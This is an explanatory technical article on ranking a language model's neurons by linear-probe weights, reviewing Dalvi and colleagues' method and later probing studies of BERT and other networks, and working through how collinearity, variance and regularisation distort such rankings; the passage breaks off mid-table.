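# Ranking neurons by linear-probe weights, and why the ranking depends on collinearity, variance and regularisation

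## What it means to look for a property in individual neurons

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a neural network's internal activity. Researchers often use probes to study language models, whose internal activity is a long list of unlabelled numbers, one for each neuron. If a probe can recover the property from those numbers, the network's representation carries information about it. Some researchers also use the trained probe to find which neurons carry that information. The probe gives each neuron a weight, so the quickest way is to rank the neurons by the size of their weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ranked the neurons of translation and language models this way in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*,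 doubted that weights were a robust guide.

### Activations, neurons and labels

BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, passes a sentence through a stack of layers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of the base version outputs a vector of 768 numbers, called activations. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any network component. A neuron in this sense is a position in the vector, so neuron 317 of a layer is the 317th number in every token's vector.

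To find out whether and where BERT encodes grammatical number, a researcher takes a corpus in which annotators have marked each noun as singular or plural, runs the sentences through BERT without changing the network, and stores each noun's vector from one chosen layer. When BERT splits a noun into pieces, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues average the pieces' vectors. The researcher leaves out words that lack the property, such as "pizza" when the property is gender, an example from Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021).

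The result is a probing dataset with one row per noun, 768 columns of activations and one column for the label. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues split theirs into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choosing neurons, and a test set for measuring how well the chosen neurons do on unseen words.

### The linear probe

Write h₁, …, h₇₆₈ for the activations of one noun. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which computes

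p(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈)))

where w₁ is the weight on neuron 1, and so on, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant so that the labels in the training data come out as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

The role of a weight is easier to see in terms of odds. The odds of "plural" are p / (1 − p), and their logarithm is a plain weighted sum:

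log [p / (1 − p)] = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈

If neuron 1's activation rises by one unit while the other 767 stay fixed, the predicted log-odds rise by w₁, which multiplies the odds by exp(w₁). A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, so a probability of 50% becomes 67% and one of 90% becomes 95%. A weight of −0.7 roughly halves the odds. Rankings use the absolute value because the sign only shows which label becomes more likely as the activation rises. With more than two labels, the probe has a separate weight for each combination of neuron and label.

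A weight describes how the probe's output changes when one neuron changes and the other 767 stay fixed. On real text, neurons tend to change together, so a change in one neuron alone may never occur.

One reason to use a linear classifier is that a more flexible one could memorise which word goes with which label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on randomly assigned word labels. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while for non-linear probes the gap tended to be small. Dalvi and colleagues used a linear probe for the more practical reason that its weights can serve directly as importance scores.

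### Extrinsic and intrinsic probing

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use the term "extrinsic probing" for work that tests only whether a property can be predicted from a representation. Intrinsic probing also examines how the representation encodes the property, and in particular which neurons correlate with it. For grammatical number, an extrinsic result might be that a probe using all 768 neurons labels 95% of unseen nouns correctly. An intrinsic result might be that a probe using only a dozen of them is nearly as accurate, or that no small group gives similar accuracy.

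Intrinsic probing assumes that single coordinates are a sensible place to look for a property, but they may not be. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish the units inside a layer from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Each unit inside a layer passes separately through a non-linear function, which makes it more likely to have a meaning of its own. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match, changing every coordinate without changing the network's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see no reason, quirks of optimisation aside, to expect properties to line up with single coordinates there. BERT's layer outputs are normalised sums of much the same kind, so a property could lie along one direction in that space and still be spread thinly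 over all 768 neurons.

### Rankings and best subsets

A neuron ranking orders all the neurons from most to least relevant to a property. The first k neurons in the ranking form a subset of size k. The best subset of size k is the one that carries the most information about the property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measure this with a probe that takes only the subset's activations as input. They sum log p(correct label | activations in the subset) over held-out words, and the best subset is the one with the largest sum.

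A ranking cannot always give the best subset of neurons at every size. Suppose there are three neurons and equal numbers of singular and plural nouns. Let s be +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and let u and v be independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviations of 2 and 1.

- Neuron A = s + u
- Neuron B = u
- Neuron C = s + v

C is the best single neuron, allowing 84% accuracy, compared with 69% for A and 50% for B, which is pure noise. But A − B equals s exactly, so A and B together allow 100%, compared with 87% for A and C and 84% for B and C. A ranking of these neurons therefore cannot put the best single neuron first and also have the best pair in the top two places.

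Trying every subset of neurons to find the best one is infeasible for BERT's 768-dimensional representations. A researcher could test all 294,528 pairs, but there are about 10⁷⁹ subsets of size 50 and 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹, subsets of all sizes. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the naive method would train a separate probe for each subset. There are 768! possible rankings of the neurons, a number with 1,885 digits.

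The probing papers describe subset selection as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof they cite, from *Computing Optimal Subsets* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2007), is about choosing a preferred set of items given a specification of preferences, rather than probes specifically. For linear regression, *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) attributes the hardness to the limit on how many features may be selected, and reports that standard exact software can handle at most about 30 features.

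NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, and particular cases can be tractable. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, report exact solutions for sparse logistic regression with tens of thousands of features, within minutes. Gurnee and colleagues applied an algorithm of this type to neurons and obtained provably optimal subsets, but only for small k and after first filtering out the less promising neurons. Most work on neuron ranking uses an approximation, either scoring every neuron once and sorting, as Dalvi and colleagues do with weights, or adding one neuron at a time according to how much it improves prediction.

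### Three ways to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of held-out words for which the probe assigns the highest probability to the correct label. Held-out log-likelihood is the sum or average of the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label, so it also depends on how high that probability is. A perfect log-likelihood is zero, and all other values are negative.

Take four held-out nouns, two singular and two plural, and three probes that each get three of them right.

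| Probe | Probability of the correct label, noun by noun | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood (bits) | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 75% | −0.44 | 0.56 |
| Q | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 75% | −0.88 | 0.12 |
| R | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 75% | −1.77 | −0.77 |

P and Q make the same mistake, but P gives the correct labels of the other three nouns much higher probabilities, and only the log-likelihood reflects this difference. R shows the drawback of this sensitivity, because one wrong label with a probability of 99% outweighs three good predictions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had this problem when they selected neurons by log-likelihood. They kept adding neurons even after the score had begun to fall, because some of those neurons still raised accuracy.

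Normalised mutual information, in the last column, puts the log-likelihood on a scale that allows comparison between properties. It starts from the entropy of the labels, which is the uncertainty about a noun's label before anyone looks at its activations: 1 bit here, since singular and plural are equally common. The average log-likelihood with its sign reversed estimates the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The metric is the share removed:

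(entropy − remaining uncertainty) / entropy

For P this is (1 − 0.44) / 1 = 0.56. True mutual information is never negative, so R's −0.77 is an error from the probe. A poor probe overstates the remaining uncertainty, so the estimate is a lower bound on the information in the activations. A low value may mean that the neurons carry little information or that the probe fits them badly.

The correction for entropy matters when one label dominates. For Latin, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label also scores 65%, and the normalised mutual information was roughly zero. Accuracy can also mislead because, according to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), it can be similar for genuine linguistic labels and for tags that researchers assigned to words at random.

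### What "important neuron" can mean

Papers in this area call neurons important, salient or informative, and use these words for at least four claims. The three artificial neurons above are enough to distinguish most of these claims.

A neuron can be informative alone, meaning that its activation helps predict the label without any other neuron. A and C are informative in this way, but B is not. A neuron can also be informative given other neurons, meaning that adding it to a particular set improves prediction. B is informative in this sense once the set includes A, because B cancels A's noise. C is the best predictor alone, but adding it to A and B doesn't improve prediction.

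A particular trained probe may also rely on a neuron. A probe that computes A − B relies on B, since setting B to zero reduces its accuracy from 100% to the 69% that A allows. Another probe need not rely on B. If the vector held an exact copy of B, a second probe could use the copy instead and make identical predictions.

Or the network itself may use the neuron, so that changing its activation changes the network's output. A probing dataset cannot show whether it does, because, as Belinkov stresses, researchers train the probe separately from the network, and its success shows only a correlation. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes an experiment by Vanmassenhove and colleagues on a translation network. A classifier predicted tense from the network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79%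 of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that some of the information was lost before the output.

### Stability and correctness

Whatever kind of importance a ranking measures, a researcher can test how much it changes when the work is repeated. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) defines the robustness of a selection method as its sensitivity to small changes in the training set. The usual test is to rerun the method on several subsamples and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation compares whole rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The Jaccard index compares only the top k, dividing the number of neurons that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two top-100 lists with 70 neurons in common score 70/130, or 0.54. If the ranking comes from a probe, the researcher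 can also vary the random seed, the scaling of the activations and the penalty on the weights.

*Feature Selection* (2016), a survey, reports that many well-known feature-selection algorithms have low stability under small changes to the data. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. Sorting neurons by their position in the vector gives the same order every time, and that order has nothing to do with grammatical number. In *A comparative study on feature selection for a risk prediction model* (2024), on colorectal cancer, the most stable ranking algorithm reached a Spearman correlation of 0.712 across subsamples, but the rankings that led to the best predictions came from two other methods, both only moderately stable. An unstable ranking can also be harmless. If two neurons are near-copies, their order may flip from run to run although either would serve equally well.

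Dalvi and colleagues train one probe and use its weights to score the importance of every neuron, which takes little compute. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that selecting neurons by predictive performance would be more robust, because weights are sensitive to collinearity (strong correlation among neurons), variance and regularisation (the penalty on weights). A score that shifts with these factors may not measure any of the four kinds of importance.

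## How Dalvi et al. turn probe weights into a ranking

Dalvi and colleagues call their method linguistic correlation analysis. After training the probe, they rank the neurons separately for each label and then merge the lists into one ranking. For example, 44 part-of-speech tags give 44 lists, and the final order of the neurons can depend on how the lists are merged, even for the same trained probe.

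### From activations to one list per label

With more than two labels, the logistic regression first computes a score for each label l:

score(l) = b(l) + w(l,1)h₁ + w(l,2)h₂ + …

where w(l,1) is neuron 1's weight for label l and b(l) is that label's constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(l | h) = exp(score(l)) / (sum of exp(score) over all labels)

With 2,000 neurons and 44 tags, the probe has 88,000 weights. Training chooses them to make this quantity as small as possible:

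−Σ log p(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |w| + λ₂ Σ w²

The first term measures how badly the probe predicts the training labels. The other two form the elastic net, a penalty on the weights. The λ₁ term (L1) pushes many weights to exactly zero, which singles out individual neurons. When neurons are correlated, it tends to keep one and drop the others, while the λ₂ term (L2) tends to spread the weight across the group. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected a network to contain some specialised neurons and some groups that carry a property together. After trying a grid of values, they set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001.

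To rank the neurons for one label, such as "noun", they sort that label's weights by absolute value.

### Merging the lists

Dalvi and colleagues' Algorithm 1 merges the lists using weight mass, their term for the sum of the absolute weights for one label. It starts with a low threshold, such as 1% of the mass. For each label, it takes neurons from the top of the list until their absolute weights add up to that share of the label's mass. It pools the neurons from all the labels and puts them at the top of the ranking. Then it raises the threshold, repeats the selection, and appends any neurons not yet in the ranking. At 100%, the ranking includes every neuron with a non-zero weight.

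Take four neurons and two labels, A and B, with these absolute weights:

| Neuron | Weight for A | Share of A's mass | Weight for B | Share of B's mass | Mean absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 2.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 0.1 | 10% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 0.2 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.80 |

At a threshold of 1%, neuron 1 is enough for label A and neuron 4 is enough for label B, so both enter at once. When the threshold passes 50%, A needs a second neuron, and neuron 2 enters. When it passes 60%, B needs a second neuron too, and neuron 3 enters. The ranking is 1 and 4 together, then 2, then 3.

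This calculation includes the neuron whose weight takes the total across the threshold. Dalvi et al. do not specify whether to include it. Without it, neuron 1 enters at 50%, neuron 4 at 60%, and neurons 2 and 3 together at 80%. Neuron 4 ranks ahead of neuron 2 in both versions.

Neuron 4 ranks so high because Algorithm 1 compares each weight with the total for its own label. Its weight for B is 0.6, only a fifth of neuron 2's weight for A, but it makes up most of B's mass. (A and B are best read as two labels from a larger set. In a probe with only two labels, the L2 penalty makes their weights equal in size and opposite in sign, so both labels give the same list.)

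Antverg and Belinkov replaced Algorithm 1 with a simpler rule, which averages each neuron's absolute weights across all labels and sorts the neurons by that average. In this example, the rule gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3. They objected that Algorithm 1 takes the same number of neurons from every label for each portion of the ranking, however many neurons matter for that label. If ten neurons matter for label A and two for label B, they argue, the first ten places go to five neurons for each label, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. They also got better results with the average in early experiments and considered it better suited to large sets of labels.

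As printed, however, Algorithm 1 takes the same share of mass from each label, which need not mean the same number of neurons. Suppose ten neurons share A's mass equally and two share B's. When the threshold has just passed 70%, A has contributed eight neurons and B two, and the algorithm treats all ten of the selected neurons as important.

The printed algorithm has a related problem, though, when a label's weight is spread across many neurons. If all 2,000 weights for a label were equal, that label would contribute 20 neurons at the 1% threshold, while a label with one dominant weight would contribute one. A label can therefore fill many of the top places even though the probe has found no particularly useful neurons for it.

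Averaging has the opposite weakness, because labels with small weights hardly affect the result. Most of neuron 4's average of 0.8 comes from its weight for A. If that weight were 0, the average would be 0.3 and neuron 4 would rank last, even though it has by far the largest weight for B. Neither rule is correct in general. Algorithm 1 suits a researcher who wants every label represented near the top, and averaging suits one who wants the neurons with the largest weights overall.

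### The original experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and were standard for language before transformers such as BERT. Some of the LSTMs translated between English and French or from German into English. The others were language models trained on the source-language side of the same texts. Each translation network's encoder, which reads the source sentence, produced 2,000 activations per word.

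Dalvi et al. trained probes to predict part of speech, morphology (finer distinctions such as person and number) and, for English, semantic tags such as "location". For most of these properties, they used 20,000 sentences for training and 4,000 for testing. Automatic taggers supplied the part-of-speech and morphological labels, so those probes learned to reproduce the taggers' output, including any mistakes.

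To check that the probes' weights meant something, Dalvi et al. compared each probe with a baseline that ignores context. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. They then tested the rankings by keeping only the top or bottom 10% of neurons. In the masking test, they set all other activations to zero and reused the trained probe. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on the selected neurons. All figures in the table are accuracies in per cent.

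| Network and property | Baseline | All neurons | Masking: top 10% | Masking: bottom 10% | Retraining: top 10% | Retraining: bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| Translation, English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
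| Translation, German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Translation, French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| Translation, German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| Language model, French part of speech | 92.8 | 92.4 | 41.6 | 23.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| Language model, English part of speech | 91.6 | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
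| Language model, English semantic tags | 84.2 | 86.0 | 49.7 | 21.9 | 78.9 | 67.8 |
| Language model, German part of speech | 89.3 | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| Language model, French morphology | 89.5 | 90.1 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| Language model, German morphology | 83.7 | 86.5 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 78.3 | 66.1 |

Several probes barely beat the baseline, and two fall below it. The French part-of-speech probe on the language model, which Dalvi and colleagues mention, scores 92.4% against a baseline of 92.8%. The French morphology probe on the translation network scores 88.0% against 89.5%.

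The baseline uses only the identity of the word, so a probe that does no better may just be identifying the word from the activations and learning which tag usually goes with it. Its largest weights could then belong to neurons that help identify particular words rather than neurons that represent grammatical categories. The English semantic-tag probe on the translation network beats the baseline by almost six points, which is better evidence of something beyond word identity.

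### Why masking and retraining give such different results

For English part of speech in the translation network, the bottom 10% of neurons reach 15.8% under masking and 80.6% after retraining. A small example shows how the same neurons can do so badly in one test and so well in the other. Suppose two neurons, X and Y, both have activation 0 for singular nouns and 2 for plural nouns, and that training has produced this score for "plural":

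score = −3.1 + 3X + 0.1Y

A positive score means "plural" and a negative one "singular". The score is −3.1 for singular nouns and +3.1 for plural ones, so the probe is always right. Masking Y lowers the plural score only to +2.9, and the probe still makes no errors. Masking X lowers the plural score to −2.9, so the probe labels every noun singular and accuracy falls to 50% if the two labels are equally common. But Y contains exactly the same information as X, so a new probe trained on Y alone could use −3 + 3Y and be right every time.

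Masking shows how much one trained probe relies on a set of neurons. The bottom neurons are almost certain to do badly in this test, because the ranking selects them for their small weights, which contribute little to the probe's scores. The probe's constant terms then decide the label for nearly every word. In Dalvi and colleagues' English part-of-speech experiments, accuracy levelled off at 14.3% when the regularisation penalty was heavy enough to suppress the weights, which suggests that the probe was giving every word the same tag. Accuracy with the bottom neurons was only slightly higher, at 15.8%.

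Keeping only the top 10% of neurons and masking the rest also lowers accuracy, from 93.5% to 69.8%, because training fitted their weights and the constants together with the weights of the other 90%. Keeping the top 20% raises accuracy to 84.1%.

Retraining removes this dependence on the old weights, so it is the better test of how much information a set of neurons carries. On this test, the bottom 200 neurons of the translation encoder carry a lot of information about part of speech. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the network spreads the information across many neurons, with more of it near the top of the ranking. The bottom neurons may each carry little information, since a probe with 200 inputs can combine many weak signals. Even so, a small weight is poor evidence that a neuron has nothing to contribute.

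The top 10% of neurons still beat the bottom 10% for all twelve combinations of network and property, by 8.5 points for English part of speech in the translation network. Across parts of speech and semantic tags, the average gap after retraining was 12.8 points for the translation networks and 25.5 for the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the translation networks may distribute information more widely, but they also note that architecture could explain the smaller gap. The translation encoder reads in both directions, while the language model reads in only one. With layers of the same size, the language model therefore has half as many neurons, and its bottom 10% is a smaller set.

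The experiments compare the top of the ranking with the bottom but not with randomly chosen neurons, so they show only that the ranking is better than its reverse. After retraining, the top 10% of neurons beat the word-by-word baseline in only two of the twelve cases, English semantic tags and German part of speech, both in the translation network.

### Does the number of neurons show how focused a property is?

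Dalvi and colleagues also used the weights to test whether a network encodes a property in a few neurons or many. For each label, they counted how many of the top neurons made up 25% of the weight mass. In the translation networks, nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen neurons. The end-of-sentence mark, question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions took fewer than ten, and the months of the year took only a couple. They concluded that open classes of words, which gain new members easily, are spread over many more neurons than closed classes, which are small and fixed.

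The count is an unreliable basis for this conclusion because it depends on the many small weights as well as the few large ones. Suppose a label has one weight of 5 and 1,999 weights of 0.0075. The total is about 20, and the largest weight alone reaches 25% of it, so the count is one. If a weaker penalty doubled the small weights to 0.015, the total would be about 35 and the count would rise to 251. The largest weight would be the same in both probes, and their predictions might hardly differ.

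Redundancy can also inflate the count. If a network contained 30 near-copies of one noun neuron, the L2 penalty would tend to spread the weight among them, and nouns would look distributed even though any one copy would be enough. A rare label may look focused because it contributes little to the prediction term of the loss, so the penalty can more easily push its weights to zero. And since a closed class contains few words, a handful of neurons that respond to those words could be enough to predict it. That would explain the small counts without any difference in how the network represents grammatical categories.

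Some of the evidence for focused neurons does not depend on the count. In the English–French model, Dalvi and colleagues listed the ten words that most strongly activated neuron 1925. Nine were names of months, and the tenth was "presidential". The top ten for neuron 1590 were all numbers. These lists support the claim that single neurons can be quite specific to a small class of words, but they do not show that nouns need dozens of neurons. A researcher could test that by retraining the probe on larger and larger subsets of neurons and recording how many each label needs to reach a fixed accuracy.

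### From LSTMs to transformers

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to ELMo, which is built from LSTMs, and to three pre-trained transformers (Transformer-ELMo, BERT and XLNet). They joined all of a network's layers into one vector, which has 9,984 neurons for BERT and XLNet, and trained a single probe on it. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking (marking phrases) and CCG supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,272 detailed syntactic roles.

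Durrani and colleagues also added a random set of neurons to the masking test. With 20% of BERT's neurons, the part-of-speech probe reached 90.2% accuracy on the top set, 28.5% on the random set and 16.9% on the bottom set. For CCG supertagging the accuracies were much closer, at 75.1%, 71.1% and 59.1%. They think the random neurons did well on CCG because the task is complex, which makes a network spread the information more widely. But the L1 penalty was also 100 times weaker on the CCG probe than on the part-of-speech probe, which would itself spread the weight more evenly and make the choice of neurons matter less under masking.

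The size of the gap between top and bottom neurons also calls for some caution. Durrani and colleagues chose the penalty with an automated search that partly rewarded a wide gap between the top and bottom 20% under masking. They then confirmed the rankings with the same kind of test, so their choice of penalty already favoured a wide gap.

In their next experiment, Dalvi et al. retrained the probe on only the top neurons, adding 1% of the network at a time until its accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's. For part-of-speech tagging, 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons gave 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for all of them. Chunking took about 1,000 neurons and CCG supertagging about 1,500. In Transformer-ELMo, CCG supertagging took 2,365 neurons, a third of the network.

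The smaller probes were also less able to memorise. Durrani and colleagues measured this with Hewitt and Liang's method, which compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones. For BERT's part-of-speech probe, the gap rose from 14.5 to 31.7 points when they cut the neurons to 400. They take this as evidence that the selection is effective, but any probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorise, and they don't report the gap for 400 random neurons.

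Because a single probe covered every layer, the ranking also showed which layers the top neurons came from. In most of the networks, the top neurons for part of speech came mainly from the lower layers and those for CCG supertagging from the higher ones, but BERT's were spread across all its layers. Durrani and colleagues consider this method sharper than training one probe per layer. Liu and colleagues had earlier trained separate probes on Transformer-ELMo and found that layer 1 was best for part of speech, with layers 2 and 3 almost as good, whereas the weight ranking clearly favoured layer 1. The sharper result may not be more accurate, because if three layers contain nearly the same information, one with a slight advantage can receive most of the weight.

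### Random neurons do almost as well after retraining

The comparison that the early experiments lacked came in Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*. They selected equally large sets of neurons from the top of the ranking, from the bottom and at random, and trained a new probe on each. The networks included RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and multilingual models. Some of the results, again as accuracies in per cent, were:

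| Network and task | Neurons kept | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech | 5% | 96.2 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| XLNet, part of speech | 5% | 96.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| BERT, semantic tags | 5% | 92.1 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| BERT, chunking | 10% | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Multilingual BERT, English part of speech | 5% | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| BERT, English dependency labels | 15% | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |

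Across BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, random neurons scored within three points of the top ones on part of speech, semantic tags and chunking. In multilingual BERT, the top, random and bottom sets performed almost equally well on English part of speech. The ranking still has some value. On part of speech in BERT, the top neurons score about 0.2 points below the full network, while random ones score about two points below it. But each set contains 5% of the network, or about 500 neurons, and almost any 500 neurons can predict the property fairly well. Sets of ten or twenty would be a harder test of a ranking.

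In other networks, the choice of neurons matters far more. Durrani and colleagues repeated the comparison of top and bottom neurons after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). When they fine-tuned XLNet to judge whether a sentence answers a question, part-of-speech accuracy using the bottom 5% of neurons fell from 91.2% to 10.4%, while the top 5% still reached 94.7%. After the same fine-tuning, BERT's bottom neurons still reached 93.5%. The ranking can therefore separate informative neurons from uninformative ones when a network contains both, but in BERT it mostly orders neurons that can replace one another.

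The same experiments offer some evidence on how to merge the labels, but they don't settle the dispute. For another comparison in the masking test, Durrani and colleagues selected 20% of the neurons by "weight magnitude". For part of speech in BERT, these neurons reached 67.9%, against 90.2% for the neurons that Algorithm 1 ranked highest. If they used the probe's weights, the result suggests that merging the labels one by one works much better than an overall sort, which would count against the averaging rule that Antverg and Belinkov preferred. But Durrani and colleagues don't specify whether they mean the probe's weights or the network's own, and if they mean the network's, the experiment didn't test the averaging rule.

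Durrani and colleagues also cite work by Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2024) that used the method to analyse pre-trained speech models. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) had large language models, rather than human annotators or conventional taggers, label the concepts before the neuron analysis. Both changes let researchers study more properties, but the ranking still comes from the probe's weights. The retraining results show that those weights can be small for neurons that predict the property well, most likely because other neurons already supply the same information.

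## Collinearity: what a weight measures when neurons are correlated

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues mention collinearity in one sentence but don't derive its effect. The derivation is short if the activations for each label follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, because the best weights then have an exact formula.

### A formula for the ideal weights

Suppose singular and plural nouns are equally common, and the activations of each group follow a multivariate Gaussian, with different means but the same covariance matrix S. The mean difference d has one entry per neuron, which is the neuron's average activation on plural nouns minus its average on singular ones. S describes how the neurons vary among nouns with the same label. Its diagonal contains the variance of each neuron, and the other entries contain the covariance of each pair.

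For a Gaussian with mean m, the log density of a noun's activations h is, up to a constant,

−½ (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

The log-odds of "plural" are the plural log density minus the singular one. Both contain the term −½ hᵀS⁻¹h, which cancels, and the rest is linear in h:

log [p / (1 − p)] = constant + (S⁻¹d)ᵀh

This is a logistic regression with weights w = S⁻¹d. With unlimited data and no penalty, training would arrive at exactly these weights.

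If the neurons are uncorrelated among nouns with the same label, and each has a variance of 1, then each weight equals that neuron's mean difference. Otherwise every weight depends on the other neurons too. For neuron j, the formula becomes

wⱼ = (dⱼ − the difference that the other neurons predict) / (the variance that the other neurons leave unexplained)

The prediction comes from a linear regression of neuron j on all the others, among nouns with the same label. A weight therefore measures what a neuron contributes to the probe beyond all the others.

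The same quantities determine the accuracy of the ideal probe, which is Φ(½√(dᵀS⁻¹d)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For one neuron with a variance of 1 and a mean difference of 1, this accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%. All the neurons in the examples below have a variance of 1, so differences in scale don't affect the weights.

### Ten good neurons that rank below ten weak ones

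Suppose there are 20 neurons. The first ten each have a mean difference of 1, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.9 among nouns with the same label. The other ten each have a mean difference of 0.2 and are independent of every other neuron. A probe can reach 69% accuracy using any one of the first ten alone, and 54% using any one of the other ten.

By symmetry, the first ten neurons all have the same weight w. The formula w = S⁻¹d is equivalent to Sw = d, which for each of these neurons gives w + 9 × 0.9w = 1, so w = 1/9.1, or about 0.11. The ten weak neurons each have a weight of 0.2, so they all rank above the good ones. A probe on the top ten neurons in this ranking can reach 62% accuracy, which is lower than a probe on any single neuron in the bottom ten can reach.

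The good neurons have small weights because there are so many of them. The next table varies the size of the correlated group.

| Neurons in the group | Weight of each | Sum of the weights | Accuracy of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 69.6% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.09 | 69.9% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 70.0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 70.1% |

The total weight of the group barely changes, but each neuron's share shrinks as the group grows. With six neurons, each share is below 0.2. A neuron can therefore fall in the ranking because other neurons resemble it, even though its own relation to grammatical number has not changed. Such dilution could help explain why Dalvi and colleagues' bottom-ranked neurons did so well after retraining.

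A small weight still correctly measures what one neuron adds to the rest. All 20 neurons together allow 73.0% accuracy, and removing one of the ten correlated neurons makes almost no difference. But the weights can mislead a researcher who uses them to choose a set, because removing all ten correlated neurons lowers accuracy to 62.4%. The best set of ten has two correlated neurons and eight weak ones, and allows 72.1%. Ranking by weight can't find this set because it puts all the weak neurons first.

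Experiments that switch neurons off can have the same problem. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a group of six neurons, with nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in their layers switched off. The test used KL divergence to measure how far the network's predictions shifted, with zero meaning no change. Removing any one of the six gave a divergence of only 0.06 to 0.07, so scoring each neuron by removing it alone would have made all six look unimportant. Removing a particular pair raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20.

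### A neuron with no information and a large weight

Correlation can also make a weight much too large, if the aim is to find neurons that carry the property. Take two neurons with a correlation of 0.9. Neuron 1 has a mean difference of 1, and neuron 2 has a mean difference of 0, so neuron 2 alone is no better than a coin toss. For two neurons the formula gives

w₁ = (d₁ − 0.9d₂) / 0.19 = 5.26

w₂ = (d₂ − 0.9d₁) / 0.19 = −4.74

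The probe computes 5.26 × (h₁ − 0.9h₂). Among nouns with the same label, most of the variation in neuron 1 also appears in neuron 2, so subtracting 0.9h₂ removes it. The variance falls from 1 to 0.19 while the difference between the singular and plural means stays at 1, so accuracy rises from 69% to 87%. Neurons A and B in the earlier example are the extreme case, where A − B recovered the label exactly.

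In a larger layer, neuron 2 would rank very high. An independent neuron with a mean difference of 4 would allow 97.7% accuracy on its own, but would rank below neuron 2 because its weight would be 4.

The next table keeps neuron 1 and the correlation fixed and varies the mean difference of neuron 2.

| Mean difference of neuron 2 | Accuracy of neuron 2 alone | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 | Accuracy of both |
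|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 69.6% |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 69.1% |
| 0.8 | 65.5% | 1.47 | −0.53 | 69.6% |
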